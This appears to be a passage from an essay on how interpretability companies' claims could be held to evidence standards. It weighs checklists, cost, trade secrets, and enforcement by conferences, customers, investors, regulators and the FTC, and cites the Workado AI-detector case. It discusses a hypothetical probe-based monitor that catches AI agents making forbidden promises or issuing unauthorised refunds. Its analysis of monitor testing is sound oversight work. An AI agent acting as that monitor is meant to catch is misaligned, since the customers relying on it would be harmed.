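A completed record could make a weak claim look respectable. Tarnwell could fill in every field but still use the phrase list as its only baseline. Lan and colleagues accept that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. In reply to a similar worry, Lin and Liu say reviewers should be told how to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. The *PLOS ONE* experiment suggests the worry is justified. This is a good reason to avoid badges and yes-or-no boxes, but a weaker reason not to ask for numbers. An entry of "Baselines: yes" would have hidden the text classifier's 95, which the record shows.

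Cost is a serious objection to some of the proposals. Barez and colleagues concede that testing all five of their dimensions could be prohibitively expensive for large studies. Mahale says his measurement takes little compute compared with the search that produces a circuit, but he ran that search 1,320 times, while an ordinary analyst might run it once. Few university groups could afford that many searches on a large model.

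Most of Tarnwell's record would take almost no work to compile, since a team already knows which customers it tried and who paid. The null control is the main exception, because each random copy needs its own SAE. A small team could train ordinary probes on the random copies instead, which would still show how much wording alone can account for. Zhou and colleagues arrange their rules by effort for this reason, but arranging them by what depends on the claim would make more sense. A company asking a hospital for a seven-figure contract should be able to pay for 20 random copies, which a student's workshop paper can do without.

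Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some fields than others. A competitor could copy Tarnwell's training chats or the probe itself, and the customers' chats are private. A competitor would learn much less from the number of failed trials, the score of a standard classifier or the names of the people who checked the result. A company could let an outside assessor examine the secret material under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short opinion. Readers would then have to trust the assessor, so the record should include who paid for the opinion and whether the company could have blocked it.

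### Who could enforce the rules

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their requirements to existing submission checklists. Journals have changed company behaviour before. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing trials that hadn't been publicly registered in advance, and between May and October the number of trials on the main US registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Drug companies needed those journals to persuade doctors, whereas interpretability companies can publish on their own websites, so conferences have less power over them, though still some. Goodfire uses its *Nature* paper as a selling point, and a journal of that standing could ask for almost anything in the record.

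Customers are in a stronger position because they can refuse to pay. Suppose a contract requires Tarnwell's monitor to catch at least 90 of 100 forbidden promises from the customer's own chats. A monitor that catches 94% of such promises overall would pass about 96% of the time, and one that catches 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. Finding the 100 promises is the hard part, because if one reply in 200 contains one, someone has to read about 20,000 replies. The customer could also require a comparison with its existing software, and the right to publish the result so that the next buyer doesn't have to start again.

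Investors can ask for customer data and the results of failed trials before they invest, and they have good reason to. Once they own shares, they have much less reason to publish what they found, because bad news would lower the value of those shares. Anthropic could probably judge Goodfire's technical claims as well as anyone, but outsiders would learn nothing from a private assessment.

Regulators could require evidence directly. The passages of the AI Act that Mahale quotes call for the system's general logic and for measures that help people interpret its outputs, but they don't mention circuits or set a standard for interpretability evidence. Regulators also have time to write one, since the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

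Advertising law already applies to sales claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against Workado, which advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing. The FTC also alleged that Workado claimed to have developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

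The FTC announced a proposed settlement with Workado in April 2025 and made it final in August. Workado may not advertise how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email affected customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. The order didn't include a fine, but violating it could lead to civil penalties.

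The FTC brought this case by comparing an advertised number with a test on the kind of text customers would use, so it didn't need to understand the detector's internals. The same approach would work for a probe sold with a claimed detection rate, such as "stops 94% of unauthorised refunds". A claim like "reads your agent's intent" would be harder to check, because the FTC would first have to decide what a reasonable customer takes it to mean.

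The order binds only Workado, and the gap between 98% and 53% was very large. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a company for writing "no degradation" when one benchmark fell by two points. Advertising law can punish false slogans, but it applies much less to research papers than to sales pages, so it can't make scientists run null controls.
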